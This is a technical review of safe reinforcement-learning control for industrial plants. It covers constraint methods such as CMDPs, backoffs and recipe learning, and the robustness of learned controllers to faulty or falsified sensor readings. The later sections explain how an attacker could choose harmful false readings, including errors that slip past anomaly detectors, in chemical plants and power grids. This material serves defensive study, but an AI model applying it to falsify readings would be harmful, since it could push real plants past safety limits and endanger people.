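Suppose that running close to the limit adds 1 unit of reward per one-minute step, that each such minute has a 0.1% chance of a violation, and that a violation subtracts 500 units. The expected penalty is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units a minute, half of what the policy gains by staying there. The best policy therefore stays close to the limit all day and breaks it 1,440 × 0.001 ≈ 1.4 times on average. These violations follow from the reward, so a larger network or a longer training run would only bring the controller closer to this policy.

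Any penalty above 1,000 would reverse the choice here. The break-even penalty is the gain divided by the probability of a violation, and the designer rarely knows that probability, so even a very large penalty may be too small. With the same gain and a probability of one in 100,000 per minute, the penalty has to exceed 100,000.

A real controller can also choose how close to the limit to run. Suppose each extra degree of average temperature adds 1 per minute to the reward, and random disturbances cause the temperature to follow a normal distribution around its average, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The best policy then depends on the penalty as follows.

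| Penalty per minute over the limit | Best average temperature | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.25 °C below the limit | 0.8 minutes a day |
| 5,000 | 3.90 °C below | 1 minute in 14 days |
| 50,000 | 4.45 °C below | 1 minute in 160 days |

Each tenfold increase in the penalty cuts the time over the limit by a factor of 11 or 12, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. Exceeding the limit for one minute in 160 days may be acceptable for an office but unacceptable for a pressure vessel.

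Rare violations are also hard to learn from. In a training run of 200,000 steps, an event with a chance of one in 100,000 per step happens twice on average, so the critic has to estimate the penalty from about two cases. In about one run in seven, the event never happens and the critic has no data on it. Delay also weakens the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one-minute steps, a penalty that arrives five hours after the action that caused it counts for only 5% of its value, so training gives too little weight to pressure that builds up slowly.

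Penalties can still work well when violations are common in training and easy to avoid. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated chemical processes for comparing controllers, trained two DDPG policies on a stirred-tank reactor whose temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 K. One policy received only the reward for tracking the target concentration. The other received

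r − λ·Σ max(0, g_i),

where g_i is the distance by which the plant exceeds limit i and λ was 1. The reported violation rate was 0.0727 without the penalty and 0.0003 with it. An MPC controller with a perfect model and perfect foresight had none. The paper defines these rates as shares of episodes, but 50 test episodes cannot produce a share of 0.0003. They are probably shares of the 3,000 time steps, which would mean about 218 violations without the penalty and one with it. The unpenalised policy broke the limits mainly by overshooting after setpoint changes, which happened in training all the time.

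### On average, with a stated probability, or at every step

A controller can "satisfy its constraints" in several senses. A limit can be written as g(x) ≤ 0. For example, if a tank's temperature deviation x must not exceed 5 °C, then g(x) = x − 5.

- **On average:** E[Σ γᵗ·c(x_t)] ≤ d, where c is a cost, such as 1 for every step over the limit, and d is a budget.
- **With a stated probability:** P[g(x_t) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − α at each step, called an individual chance constraint, or P[g(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t] ≥ 1 − ω over a whole run, called a joint chance constraint.
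- **At every step:** g(x_t) ≤ 0 for every t and for every disturbance in a stated set.

An individual chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each time step, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation over a whole period. A controller can therefore satisfy an individual constraint and still break its limit on most days. If it stays within the limit with 99.9% probability in each minute, and the minutes are independent, the probability of at least one violation in a day is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or 76%. To keep the daily probability below 1%, the designer must keep the probability of a violation in each minute below about 0.0007%.

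How weak an average constraint is depends on how the cost c is defined. If c equals g, a tank that spends half its time 1 °C above the limit and half 1 °C below satisfies the constraint, because the deviations cancel. If c counts violations, the budget at least caps their expected number. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues consider constraints that hold only in expectation typically insufficient for engineering systems.

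Only the every-step version is what engineers normally mean by a limit. It requires a bound on the disturbances and a controller that avoids states from which no action can keep the plant within the limit. Safety filters and reachability analysis are designed for this version, while the training methods below are designed for the other two.

All three versions describe a controller that has finished training. The survey treats safety during learning as a separate and broader problem, because even a half-trained policy must keep the plant within its limits. Training in a simulator avoids this problem unless the controller keeps learning after installation, when any guarantee obtained for the frozen weights stops applying because the weights have changed.

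### Learning the size of the penalty

The usual formal framework for average constraints is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps the reward R and gives each limit k its own cost C_k and budget d_k:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·R] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·C_k] ≤ d_k for every k.

The standard way to solve it reintroduces a penalty but lets the training choose its size. Each limit gets a Lagrange multiplier λ_k ≥ 0, and the problem becomes

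min over λ, max over π, of E[Σ γᵗ·(R − Σ λ_k·C_k)] + Σ λ_k·d_k.

The algorithm trains the policy for a while with the current multipliers as penalty weights. It then compares each cost with its budget, raising λ_k if limit k is over budget and lowering it if limit k is under budget.

In the first example above, suppose the budget is one violation every ten days. At λ = 500 the policy causes about 14 in that time, so λ rises. When λ passes 1,000, the best policy abruptly moves away from the limit and the violations stop. λ then falls, and the policy returns to the limit. The exact optimum switches randomly between these two policies and runs close to the limit 7% of the time. This meets the budget, but each minute near the limit is as risky as before.

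*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy et al., 2024) shows how limiting the expected number of violations can enforce a joint chance constraint, which requires a run to stay within all limits with a given probability. The probability of at least one violation in a run cannot exceed the expected number of violations, because any run with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. So if the expected number of steps that violate each of K limits is at most δ, the whole run stays within all of them with probability at least 1 − Kδ. Training uses discounted sums, which undercount late violations, so the paper tightens the budget for each limit to δ(1 − γ). This is valid if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 for the length of the run (above about 0.9974 for the paper's 2,250 steps). The bound is conservative because ten violations in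 a single run count ten times.

They applied this to a simulated design for a 320 MW nuclear plant cooled by molten salt. The policy, trained with PPO, chose the plant's power output, and three PID loops below it moved the reactivity control and the pumps. The policy had to follow the grid's demand, including reductions of up to half of full power, while keeping two temperatures in the secondary circuit within limits. These limits protect components from thermal cycling, and the plant has separate safety systems for accidents. The multipliers started at zero, so the early policies followed demand and ignored the limits. To stop the policy from switching back and forth, Sun and colleagues allowed the multipliers only to rise, so training cannot lower one that has gone too high.

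Over 30 test runs, the policy with learned multipliers exceeded a limit 0.15% of the time. With fixed penalties, the share was 37% at λ = 0.1, 9.2% at 0.2, 0.33% at 0.4 and 0.49% at 0.5. Learning the multiplier avoided a search for the right penalty, but its small advantage over the best fixed value could be chance, since there is only one figure per setting. The results also fall well short of a joint guarantee, because 0.15% is about three steps per run, and the bound puts no useful limit on the probability of a violation once the expected number exceeds 1.

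The guarantee depends on training solving the constrained problem, which it may not do with neural networks. When Sun and colleagues replaced the plain network with a recurrent one, which carries a memory of earlier inputs, the plant exceeded a limit 8.0% of the time under the same constraints. They attribute this to the recurrent network's slower response when the limits changed.

It also assumes that the simulator behaves like the plant. One run of the detailed plant simulator takes days, so Sun and colleagues trained on a fast approximation of it. When they connected a policy trained this way to the detailed simulator, they had to restrict how far its action could move in one step. The policy followed demand until one temperature neared its limit, and then its actions began to oscillate and destabilised other parts of the plant. They suspect that the approximation, fitted only to smooth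 changes in load, missed how sharply reactor power responds to sudden ones. Nearing the limit seems to have set off the oscillation, because the policy then had to balance meeting demand against keeping the temperature within its limit at every step.

### Tightened limits and constrained Q-learning

Another way to reach a stated probability is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. The designer replaces g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) + b ≤ 0, where b is called a backoff. Suppose again that a temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the policy holds the average at the tightened limit, a backoff of 2.3 °C keeps the chance of a violation in any one minute to 1%. Keeping the chance over a whole day to 1% takes a backoff of up to 4.35 °C. Each extra degree may reduce production, so the designer looks for the smallest backoff that achieves the stated probability.

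Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, combined backoffs with Q-learning, a method that trains a critic Q(x, u) and has no separate actor. The controller searches for the action with the highest Q at every step, and this search gives the limits a natural place:

maximise Q(x, u) over u, subject to G_j(x, u) + b_j ≤ 0 for each limit j.

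G_j is a second network, trained to predict the worst value that g_j will take from now until the end of the batch, max over t′ ≥ t of g_j(x_t′). The runaway version of the example loop, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.5u(t), shows why the present value of g_j is not enough. The heater can lower the temperature by at most 1 °C a minute. Suppose the limit on the deviation is 8 °C and the deviation is now 5.5 °C. Even with the heater at its lowest setting, the deviation rises to 5.6, 5.72 and 5.86 °C over the next three minutes and passes 8 °C in the tenth. An accurate G would be positive for every action at 5.5 °C, and would have kept the controller from reaching that deviation.

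After training, Pan and colleagues simulate 1,000 batches with random disturbances and count the share that stays within the limits. They adjust the backoffs with a root-finding method until that share equals 1 − ω. A shorter version by Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, tunes each limit separately to its 99th percentile. With two limits, this could allow up to 2% of batches to break at least one.

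They tested the method on two simulated batch processes. In the first, cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment over 240 hours, and the controller sets the light and the nitrate feed every 20 hours. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L and the ratio of pigment to biomass below 11 mg/g. In the second, a heat-releasing reaction runs in a reactor for four hours, with a control decision every 24 minutes. The temperature must stay below 420 K and the volume below 800 litres. The target for ω was 1% in the first process and 10% in the second, which they considered harder.

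| Controller | Pigment: batches with a violation | Pigment: product | Reactor: batches with a violation | Reactor: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with backoffs | 1% | 0.166 | 9% | 532 |
| Q-learning without backoffs | 82% | 0.169 | 44% | 680 |
| MPC without backoffs | 53% | 0.168 | 66% | 714 |

Without backoffs, the limits in the search did little to prevent violations, because the controller ran the process up to the predicted limit and ordinary variation pushed it over. Backoffs reduced violations to the target, but they also reduced the amount of product by 2% in the first process and 22% in the second.

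The table shows the value of backoffs much more clearly than any advantage of learning over MPC. Pan and colleagues gave the MPC controller the average values of the uncertain parameters and no backoffs, so it ran right at its limits and crossed them about as often as one would expect. An engineer could tighten the limits in MPC in the same way, and versions of MPC that account for random disturbances already exist. The Q-learning controller was faster, needing 0.03 seconds per decision in the reactor study compared with 0.4 for MPC, but both are fast enough when decisions are 24 minutes apart.

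The probability guarantee comes from simulating the finished controller, so errors in Q or G do not invalidate it as long as some backoff compensates for them. But it covers only the disturbances in the simulator, with their assumed distributions. It is also a statistical estimate from a final check of 400 batches. A violation rate of 1% means about four of those batches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. Pan and colleagues mention a stricter version that tunes the backoffs to a confidence bound instead. The limits also apply only at the decision times, and in a reactor that heats itself, the temperature could peak undetected in the 24 minutes between them.

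The method does not protect a plant during training either. The backoffs started negative, at −500 mg/L for nitrate, so the limits were at first looser than the real ones. Pan and colleagues recommend further training on the real plant to correct the simulator's errors, but their simulated violation rates would not apply to a policy that is still changing.

### Disturbances and trends the policy has not seen

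Some violations stem more from what the policy has experienced or can observe than from the constraint method. Bloor and colleagues used PC-Gym to train SAC and DDPG policies on a reactor whose feed temperature jumped to a random value between 330 and 370 K. Within this range, SAC came closer than DDPG to the performance of MPC with perfect foresight. At 375 K, only 5 K above the range, SAC reacted too strongly and caused a large spike in reactor temperature. DDPG, which had been more sluggish within the range, did better at 375 K. A designer who compared the two policies only within the training range would therefore have chosen SAC.

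Learned controllers can also break limits because they lack information. A controller cannot tell from a room's temperature and the current weather how much heat the walls have stored or whether the load is rising. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, gave their policies a record of the last 20 or 30 observations, which a transformer network condensed into an input for the actor and critic. They tested the policies over a simulated year in a data centre with Hong Kong weather and in a mixed-use building in Greece. Neither location was among the four used for training.

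| Building and controller | Time outside the temperature band | Average power (kW) | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, fixed rules | 30.9% | 136.8 | −0.02 |
| Data centre, RL without history | 4.13% | 127.6 | 0.57 |
| Data centre, RL with history | 2.36% | 143.9 | 0.47 |
| Mixed-use, fixed rules | 35.0% | 17.5 | 0.07 |
| Mixed-use, RL without history | 46.0% | 19.0 | 0.21 |
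| Mixed-use, RL with history | 28.0% | 15.4 | 0.33 |

The controllers in the table, including the one behind the drop from 30.9% to 2.36%, were trained with SAC and TD3, which try out actions in the simulator. The paper's title refers to offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on a fixed record of past operation. Wang and colleagues add that an offline method gave similar results when it learned from data these controllers had produced, so it still depended on a controller trained in the simulator. In the data centre, the RL controller achieved most of the drop without the history. The controller with the history reduced the figure by a further 1.8 percentage points but used 13% more power than the one without it and 5% more than the rules. The band, 21 to 23 °C, is a comfort target and not a safety limit, and the rules were probably not a strong baseline, since they missed it almost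 a third of the time.

The rewards in the table show that a penalty can be a poor substitute for the limit it represents, so comparing rewards alone can hide violations. In the data centre, the controller without history earned more reward because it saved power, although it let the temperature leave the band more often. In the mixed-use building, RL without history earned more than the rules while using more power and spending more time outside the band. The reward depended on how far the temperature was from its target, whereas the violation rate counts time outside the band regardless of distance, so the controller may have avoided large deviations while allowing many small ones.

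History helped in both buildings, but the recurrent network in the power-plant study showed that memory is not a general remedy. Sun and colleagues had already given their policy a nearly complete description of the plant's state, so memory could add less.

### Learning a recipe instead of raw actions

The results described so far date from 2020 to 2024, and in all of them the network can command any action or setpoint in its range at every step. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) restricts what the controller can do. Operators of batch plants usually follow a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "raise the feed at this rate until the reactor holds this much", while PID controllers keep the temperature at the value the recipe sets. The paper keeps the sequence and the PID controllers, and lets the policy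 choose the numbers.

The test plant is a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor with several hard limits. The recipe has three phases and 14 parameters, including feed rates, temperature setpoints, PID gains and the conditions for moving to the next phase. The policy takes as input the reactor's state, the parameters already chosen and the current step, and outputs one parameter at a time. Once a phase has all its parameters, the simulator runs it to the end, and the policy then chooses the next phase's parameters based on the resulting state. The policy makes 14 decisions per batch, while a direct controller must choose the feed and two cooling-water temperatures at every sample.

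Brandner and Lucia compared recipe-learning agents with direct RL, a recipe with fixed parameters, and MPC. They trained 288 direct RL agents with different settings and rewards. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches within five hours each, and only two were over a limit in less than 5% of the states they visited. The best was over a limit in 1.54% of states, about six times per batch, and was slower than the fixed recipe. The best recipe-learning agents, one for each of three reward designs, broke no limits in the 50 batches and finished more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe. MPC, which had the exact model, was the fastest.

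The reward still only penalized violations of the limits, so the method has no more of a formal guarantee than the PC-Gym policy. But a bad choice does less damage. A poor parameter gives a slow batch or poor temperature control, but the PID controllers still respond to every measurement, and experts can restrict each parameter to a range they consider safe. The agents also have far less to learn because they make so few decisions, and most of them reached a reasonable policy. The evidence is still limited, since 50 batches without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6% per batch.

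Brandner and Lucia based the recipe's structure on how an MPC controller ran the same reactor, so part of the agents' success comes from a method that needed the exact model. They propose recipe learning mainly for plants whose models are too complex for MPC to solve in time. For those plants, experts would have to supply the structure from experience, and a poor structure would limit what the agent could achieve.

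## Wrong and manipulated sensor readings

A controller acts on sensor readings, so it can hold every reading within the limits while the plant is outside them. Sensor noise varies from sample to sample and averages out over time. A bias shifts every reading by the same amount, for instance after a bad calibration, and drift is a bias that grows over weeks as a probe ages or fouls. Someone with access to the plant's network can also falsify readings and choose the error that does the most harm.

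All four can be treated as one problem, which is to find how far the plant can move when a reading differs from the true value by at most ε. A bound that holds for the worst error of that size also holds for any noise, bias or drift within it, so nobody needs to know the cause in advance.

### How far an error moves an ordinary loop

Suppose the thermometer in the example loop reads x + b, where b is a constant bias. With the policy u = −k(x + b) and no disturbance, the tank comes to rest where x = 0.9x − 0.5k(x + b), which gives

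x = −0.5k·b / (0.1 + 0.5k).

At k = 1.5, the true temperature shifts by 88% of the bias, in the opposite direction. If the thermometer reads 1 °C too high, the tank settles 0.88 °C too cold, while the display shows it 0.12 °C too hot. An integral term makes this worse because it drives the reading exactly to the setpoint. The tank is then wrong by the full bias, and the display shows no error.

The response that makes ordinary feedback useful therefore also makes it vulnerable. At k = 1.5, the loop removes 88% of the offset that a constant load disturbance would cause without control. The two percentages are equal at every slope because the controller responds to a false deviation exactly as it does to a real one.

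An error that changes over time can do more harm than a constant one:

| Slope k | Share of a load disturbance removed | Shift from a constant bias of 0.1 °C | Largest shift from any error within ±0.1 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 0.075 °C | 0.075 °C |
| 1.5 | 88% | 0.088 °C | 0.088 °C |
| 3.0 | 94% | 0.094 °C | 0.375 °C |

At k = 3 the temperature overshoots every minute. A sensor error that changes sign every minute reinforces each overshoot, so it moves the temperature four times as far as a constant bias of the same size. Random noise rarely has this pattern for long, but someone falsifying the readings could produce it.

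How far a sensor error can shift the temperature also depends on the plant. No sensor error can push the example tank more than 10 °C from its setpoint, because that is where full heating would leave it. The runaway version of the loop, with 1.2 in place of 0.9, has no such limit. At k = 1.5, a bias of 1 °C shifts its temperature by 1.36 °C. At the same slope, a thermometer that reads 4 °C too low lets the tank rise more than 5 °C above its setpoint, and beyond that point even the lowest heater setting cannot bring it back.

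### What a steep network adds

A neural policy can have regions much steeper than any slope an engineer would choose. Where the slope is 20, a sensor error of 0.2 °C is enough to move the heater across its whole range, from −2 to +2.

If the steep region lies at the setpoint, the tank temperature oscillates by ±0.53 °C even with perfect readings. With reading errors of up to 0.5 °C, it can deviate from the setpoint by 1.36 °C. A reading half a degree too low keeps the heater fully on until the tank is more than 0.4 °C above the setpoint, and the last minute of full heating adds another degree. With a slope of 1.5 everywhere, the same errors shift the temperature by at most 0.44 °C.

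A steep region of the policy would cause no cycling if the plant seldom visits those states, so ordinary test runs might not reveal it. A faulty sensor can give the policy readings from that region. For example, if a reactor's temperature and pressure always rise together, a stuck pressure sensor produces combinations of readings that never occurred in training, and the training did not determine how the network responds to them.

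Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, make the same distinction between a weakness of the network and an intrinsic weakness of the policy. They illustrate the second with an agent that moves on a grid and looks up its actions in a table instead of using a network. The agent easily reaches its goal when its observations are correct, but errors that shift its observed position by a single cell can make it run into a trap repeatedly. A smoother network would not help this agent, just as it would not remove the 88% shift in the tank.

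### The worst case as a decision problem

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the worst-case observation problem a formal definition, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, plus a set B(s) of readings that the sensor may report when the true state is s. In the example loop, B(x) is the interval from x − ε to x + ε. An adversary ν picks one reading from this set at every step. The policy acts on that reading, and the plant moves on from its true state. The worst-case return of a policy π is

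min over ν of E[Σ γᵗ·r_t], where a_t = π(ν(s_t)) and ν(s) is in B(s).

The adversary need not be a person. It is a way of asking for the most harmful errors that the set allows.

If the policy is fixed, the plant and the policy together form a new environment for the adversary, whose actions are the false readings and whose reward is the negative of the controller's reward. A worst-case adversary therefore exists, and reinforcement learning can approximate it.

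Choosing the best policy is harder. The 2020 paper proves that, among policies that use only the current reading, there may be none that is best from every starting state. In some cases a policy that randomises its actions does better than any deterministic one, because wrong readings are less reliable at causing a particular action. Using past readings and actions can also help, since they contain information about the true state that the current reading lacks.

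The paper also bounds how much return the worst errors can cost:

loss ≤ α · max D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

Here ŝ is any reading in B(s), and D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the probabilities of the actions change, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. The bound supports training a policy whose actions change little within B(s), but it is too loose to certify a plant. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but two returns can never differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if D_TV stays below about 0.01. For a deterministic policy, D_TV is 1 whenever the action changes at all, which makes the bound uninformative.

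Researchers can seldom compute the worst case exactly for a network, so they estimate it in simulation. They usually use the gradient of the network's output, which gives the direction in which a small error changes the action most. This is quick, but it covers only one step at a time. In the example loop at k = 3, an error of 0.1 °C changes the heater's action by 0.3 whether the error is positive or negative. A one-step measure therefore cannot distinguish the constant bias from the alternating error, even though the alternating error moves the tank's temperature four times as far.

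Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in some decision processes the most harmful strategy leaves certain readings correct, so a method that distorts the action at every step cannot find it. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to choose the errors in the readings. On two simulated robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, an earlier strong method had cut the reward to less than a tenth. The trained adversary made the robots move backwards and earn a large negative reward. A gradient-based test therefore gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, and the worst case may be much greater.

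### Tests on robots, power grids and a chemical plant

*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared PPO, its predecessor TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on five simulated robots. The policies had no special training against errors. The researchers added errors to the observations or the actions and ran 100 episodes for each of six random seeds.

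On Half-Cheetah, a running robot, reward fell most as observation error grew from 0 to 10%, and further increases did less and less additional harm. Errors in the actions, by contrast, had little effect at first and more as they grew. If plants behave similarly, a modest sensor fault deserves more attention than a modest valve fault. But the robot is fast and hard to balance, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to how a slow tank that settles by itself would respond.

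The ranking of the algorithms depended on the kind of error, so a designer who relied on a single robustness test could easily choose the wrong one. SAC and TD3 coped best with simple errors that did not depend on the network's internals, and DDPG coped worst. Most algorithms did about equally well with gradient-based errors in the observations, but TD3 and DDPG were the most sensitive. SAC did very badly with gradient-based errors in its actions. Liu and colleagues suggest that SAC and TD3 benefit from using two critics and from noise during training, but they did not test this.

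Power grids are closer to process plants. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) simulated voltage regulation on a small grid with 6 buses (connection points) and on a standard 39-bus test grid. They trained policies with PPO and with A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, and compared them with a conventional controller, MPC based on a simplified grid model. All measurement errors stayed within 5%. The table gives average rewards over 200 test samples, where closer to zero is better.

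| Grid and controller | Correct readings | Random errors | Most harmful errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses, MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the small grid, both learned controllers beat MPC when readings were correct. The most harmful errors made them do far worse but hardly affected MPC. On the larger grid, these errors multiplied MPC's penalty by 1.7 and the learned controllers' penalties by more than five. In one test on the small grid, false readings led the PPO policy to charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded a power line for more than 8 of 24 hours. The researchers found such errors without access to the policies' weights, so keeping the weights secret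 is weak protection.

This is fairly direct evidence that a neural network can add vulnerability beyond that of feedback itself, though it comes from two grids and from policies not trained to withstand errors. PPO also did better on the larger grid with random errors than with correct readings, which suggests that it had not learned the task well. The errors hardly changed the active power of two generators on that grid, so some outputs were less exposed than others.

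Chen and colleagues measured their percentages on normalised states, so the percentages mean little for a plant until they are converted to physical units. For a thermometer with a range of 0 to 400 °C, an error of 5% of the range is 20 °C. A working thermometer should have a far smaller error, but a broken or falsified one could easily be that far off.

False readings can also cause a conventional controller to push a chemical plant past a safety limit. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated the Tennessee Eastman process under a published scheme of conventional control loops. About two hours after the falsified readings began, the reactor pressure passed 3,000 kPa, beyond its safety limit. A plant that replaced its learned controller with PID loops would therefore still need protection against false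 readings.

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of false sensor readings on a deep RL policy controlling a reactor or an HVAC system. The recent papers it found concern robots or general methods. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* that errors concentrated on the most critical state variables do more damage than errors spread over all of them. If this carries over to plants, a few sensors may account for most of the risk. The same group pursues a similar idea in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work since 2021, still describes research on the security of reinforcement learning as comparatively limited.

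### Training against false readings

Adversarial training defends against false readings by including them when the policy is trained in the simulator. It works less well in reinforcement learning than in image recognition, where the idea comes from. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that simply adding perturbed states to the training data often made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong errors. They cite an earlier attempt on the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21 and adversarial training raised the score under perturbation from −21 to −5.

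Choosing how strong the errors should be is difficult. An error at one step changes all later states, so harm accumulates over a run. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the policy learns nothing, while errors that are too weak produce little robustness. In the runaway version of the example loop, an adversary allowed errors of up to 5 °C could report zero whenever the tank was within 5 °C of its setpoint. No policy could then prevent a runaway from every starting temperature, because the readings would carry no information about the tank.

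Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the policy and the adversary in turns. The policy learned against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learned to exploit the updated policy, and the cycle repeated. This exposed the policy to errors aimed at its current weaknesses. They also gave the policy a recurrent network so it could compare the current reading with earlier ones, and found that this made it more robust. In a few of their four simulated environments, the method beat direct limits on the policy's slope, and combining the two gave the best results.

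The other main approach to training is to limit the slope. The 2020 method penalises the largest change in the action distribution over all readings in B(s). The smoothness penalties used against chattering mostly compare random or successive states instead. For PPO, the 2020 method measures the change with the KL divergence, another distance between probability distributions. If the policy's average action is −kx and its random spread is σ, the penalty in the example loop is ½(kε/σ)², which shrinks as the slope k falls. Zhang and colleagues report much better robustness for PPO, DDPG and a Q-learning method across ten environments. In several of these, the policies also performed better with correct readings.

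A slope limit can remove the network's steep regions, but the controller will still respond to sensor bias, as any feedback controller does. With the slope k limited to 1.5, a constant bias still shifts the tank's state by 88% of the bias. Reducing the shift to less than half the bias would require a slope below 0.2, which is too weak to control the tank well.

Training also cannot supply information that the sensor does not provide. If y = x + b is the reading in the example loop, then with a constant bias

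y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 0.5u(t) + 0.1b.

A bias of 1 °C therefore produces the same readings as a real load disturbance of 0.1 °C per minute. The controller should turn the heater down in response to the disturbance but leave it alone in response to the bias. A sudden bias makes the reading jump when it begins, and a policy with memory could learn to recognise that jump. Slow drift causes no jump, so training cannot teach a policy to distinguish it from a real disturbance using this sensor alone.

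### Redundant sensors and anomaly detection

A second thermometer can reveal that one of the two is wrong, and a third usually shows which. Suppose the tank is at its setpoint and three thermometers read 0.1, −0.1 and 5.0 °C. Their mean is 1.67 °C, but their median is 0.1 °C, and the median stays between the two good readings however wrong the third is. At k = 1.5, a lasting error of 1.67 °C would shift the tank's temperature by 1.47 °C, and one of 0.1 °C would shift it by 0.09 °C.

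The control system has to take the median of the three readings before they reach the policy. If a designer feeds all three to the policy and trains it on healthy sensors, the readings always nearly agree, so training never teaches the policy which one to ignore when they disagree. Redundancy also fails when the sensors share a fault, such as the same calibration error or a network connection through which someone can falsify all three readings.

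Many plants do not have three sensors for every variable, but their different measurements are related. Ghafouri and colleagues use these relations to detect false readings in the Tennessee Eastman process. For each critical sensor s, a model f_s predicts the reading from the other measurements and the control signals, and an alarm sounds if

|f_s(other readings) − y_s| > τ_s,

where τ_s is the alarm threshold. They trained the models on simulated 72-hour runs from 20 starting conditions.

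The researchers then assumed an attacker who knows the whole system and the detector, and computed how far a critical reading could be falsified without setting off an alarm. The detector limited the falsification, but considerable errors could still go undetected, the largest in the stripper level and the smallest in the reactor temperature. Neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression but often allowed larger undetected errors, so choosing a detector by its accuracy on normal data would often have meant choosing the more vulnerable one.

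Lowering the thresholds shrinks the errors that go undetected but causes more false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly lowered the threshold for the most exposed sensor and raised it for the least exposed, until this no longer reduced the worst undetected error. With the linear models, this substantially reduced the possible harm without increasing the total number of false alarms. However, their target was one false alarm an hour, and many control rooms would probably find 24 a day too many to take seriously.

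Detection complements robust control by limiting the sensor error ε that the controller has to withstand. If the detector catches every error above 1 °C in the example loop, the remaining errors can shift the tank temperature by at most 0.88 °C at k = 1.5, so the designer can keep the setpoint that far from the limit. This margin is sufficient only if the system responds safely to an alarm, for example by switching to another sensor or shutting down. An interlock helps only if it has its own sensor, because one that uses the controller's false reading will not trip.

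In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a second policy, trained for safety, automatically takes over when a trained classifier detects a dangerous state. Across 20 combinations of simulated system and policy, this defence succeeded in 82.6% to 100% of cases. But the simulated disturbances changed the system's true state, as a gust of wind moves an aircraft, and the classifier received that state correctly. A false sensor reading would go to both the classifier and the second policy, so these success rates do not apply to sensor faults.

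### Bounding the expected reward

Experiments show how a policy behaves only with the errors that were tested. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead proves bounds on a trained policy's expected total reward when its observations contain random errors from a known distribution.

Their method looks for a function h of the state that never overestimates the reward still to come. It has to satisfy

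r + E[h(next state)] ≥ h(present state)

in every state where the episode has not yet ended, with the average E taken over the sensor errors. Suppose h is −40 in the present state, the next reward is −5, and h averages −34 over the possible next states. Then −5 − 34 = −39, which is above −40, so the condition holds there. If it holds everywhere and h is never above 0 where episodes end, the expected total reward from this state is at least −40. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound in the same way. Under a further assumption about how quickly episodes end, the method also limits the probability that the total falls below a chosen value.

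Zhi and colleagues represent h by a second neural network. They train it on a grid of states and then check a stricter version of the condition at each grid point, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. The margin depends on the Lipschitz constants of the plant, the policy and h, so a policy whose output changes quickly with its input needs a finer grid. Any state that fails the check goes back into the training data. In tests on four small control problems, the bounds closely enclosed the results of simulations with 200 episodes per starting state.

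For a process plant, the guarantee has several gaps:

- It covers random errors with a known distribution, so it says nothing about an unknown bias, drift or a falsified reading.
- It assumes that every episode ends, which suits a batch process better than a plant that runs for months.
- The test problems had only two to four state variables, and checking becomes much more expensive as that number grows.
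- As published, the condition uses the reward for the action that a correct reading would have produced. If the reward penalises heating or valve movement, a designer would have to average that part over the errors too.

The most important gap is that the bound applies to reward, and a controller with a high expected reward can still break limits. To show that the temperature stays below its limit for every error within ±ε, an engineer has to account for all the states that such errors could produce, using reachability analysis.

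## Checking and correcting actions while the plant runs
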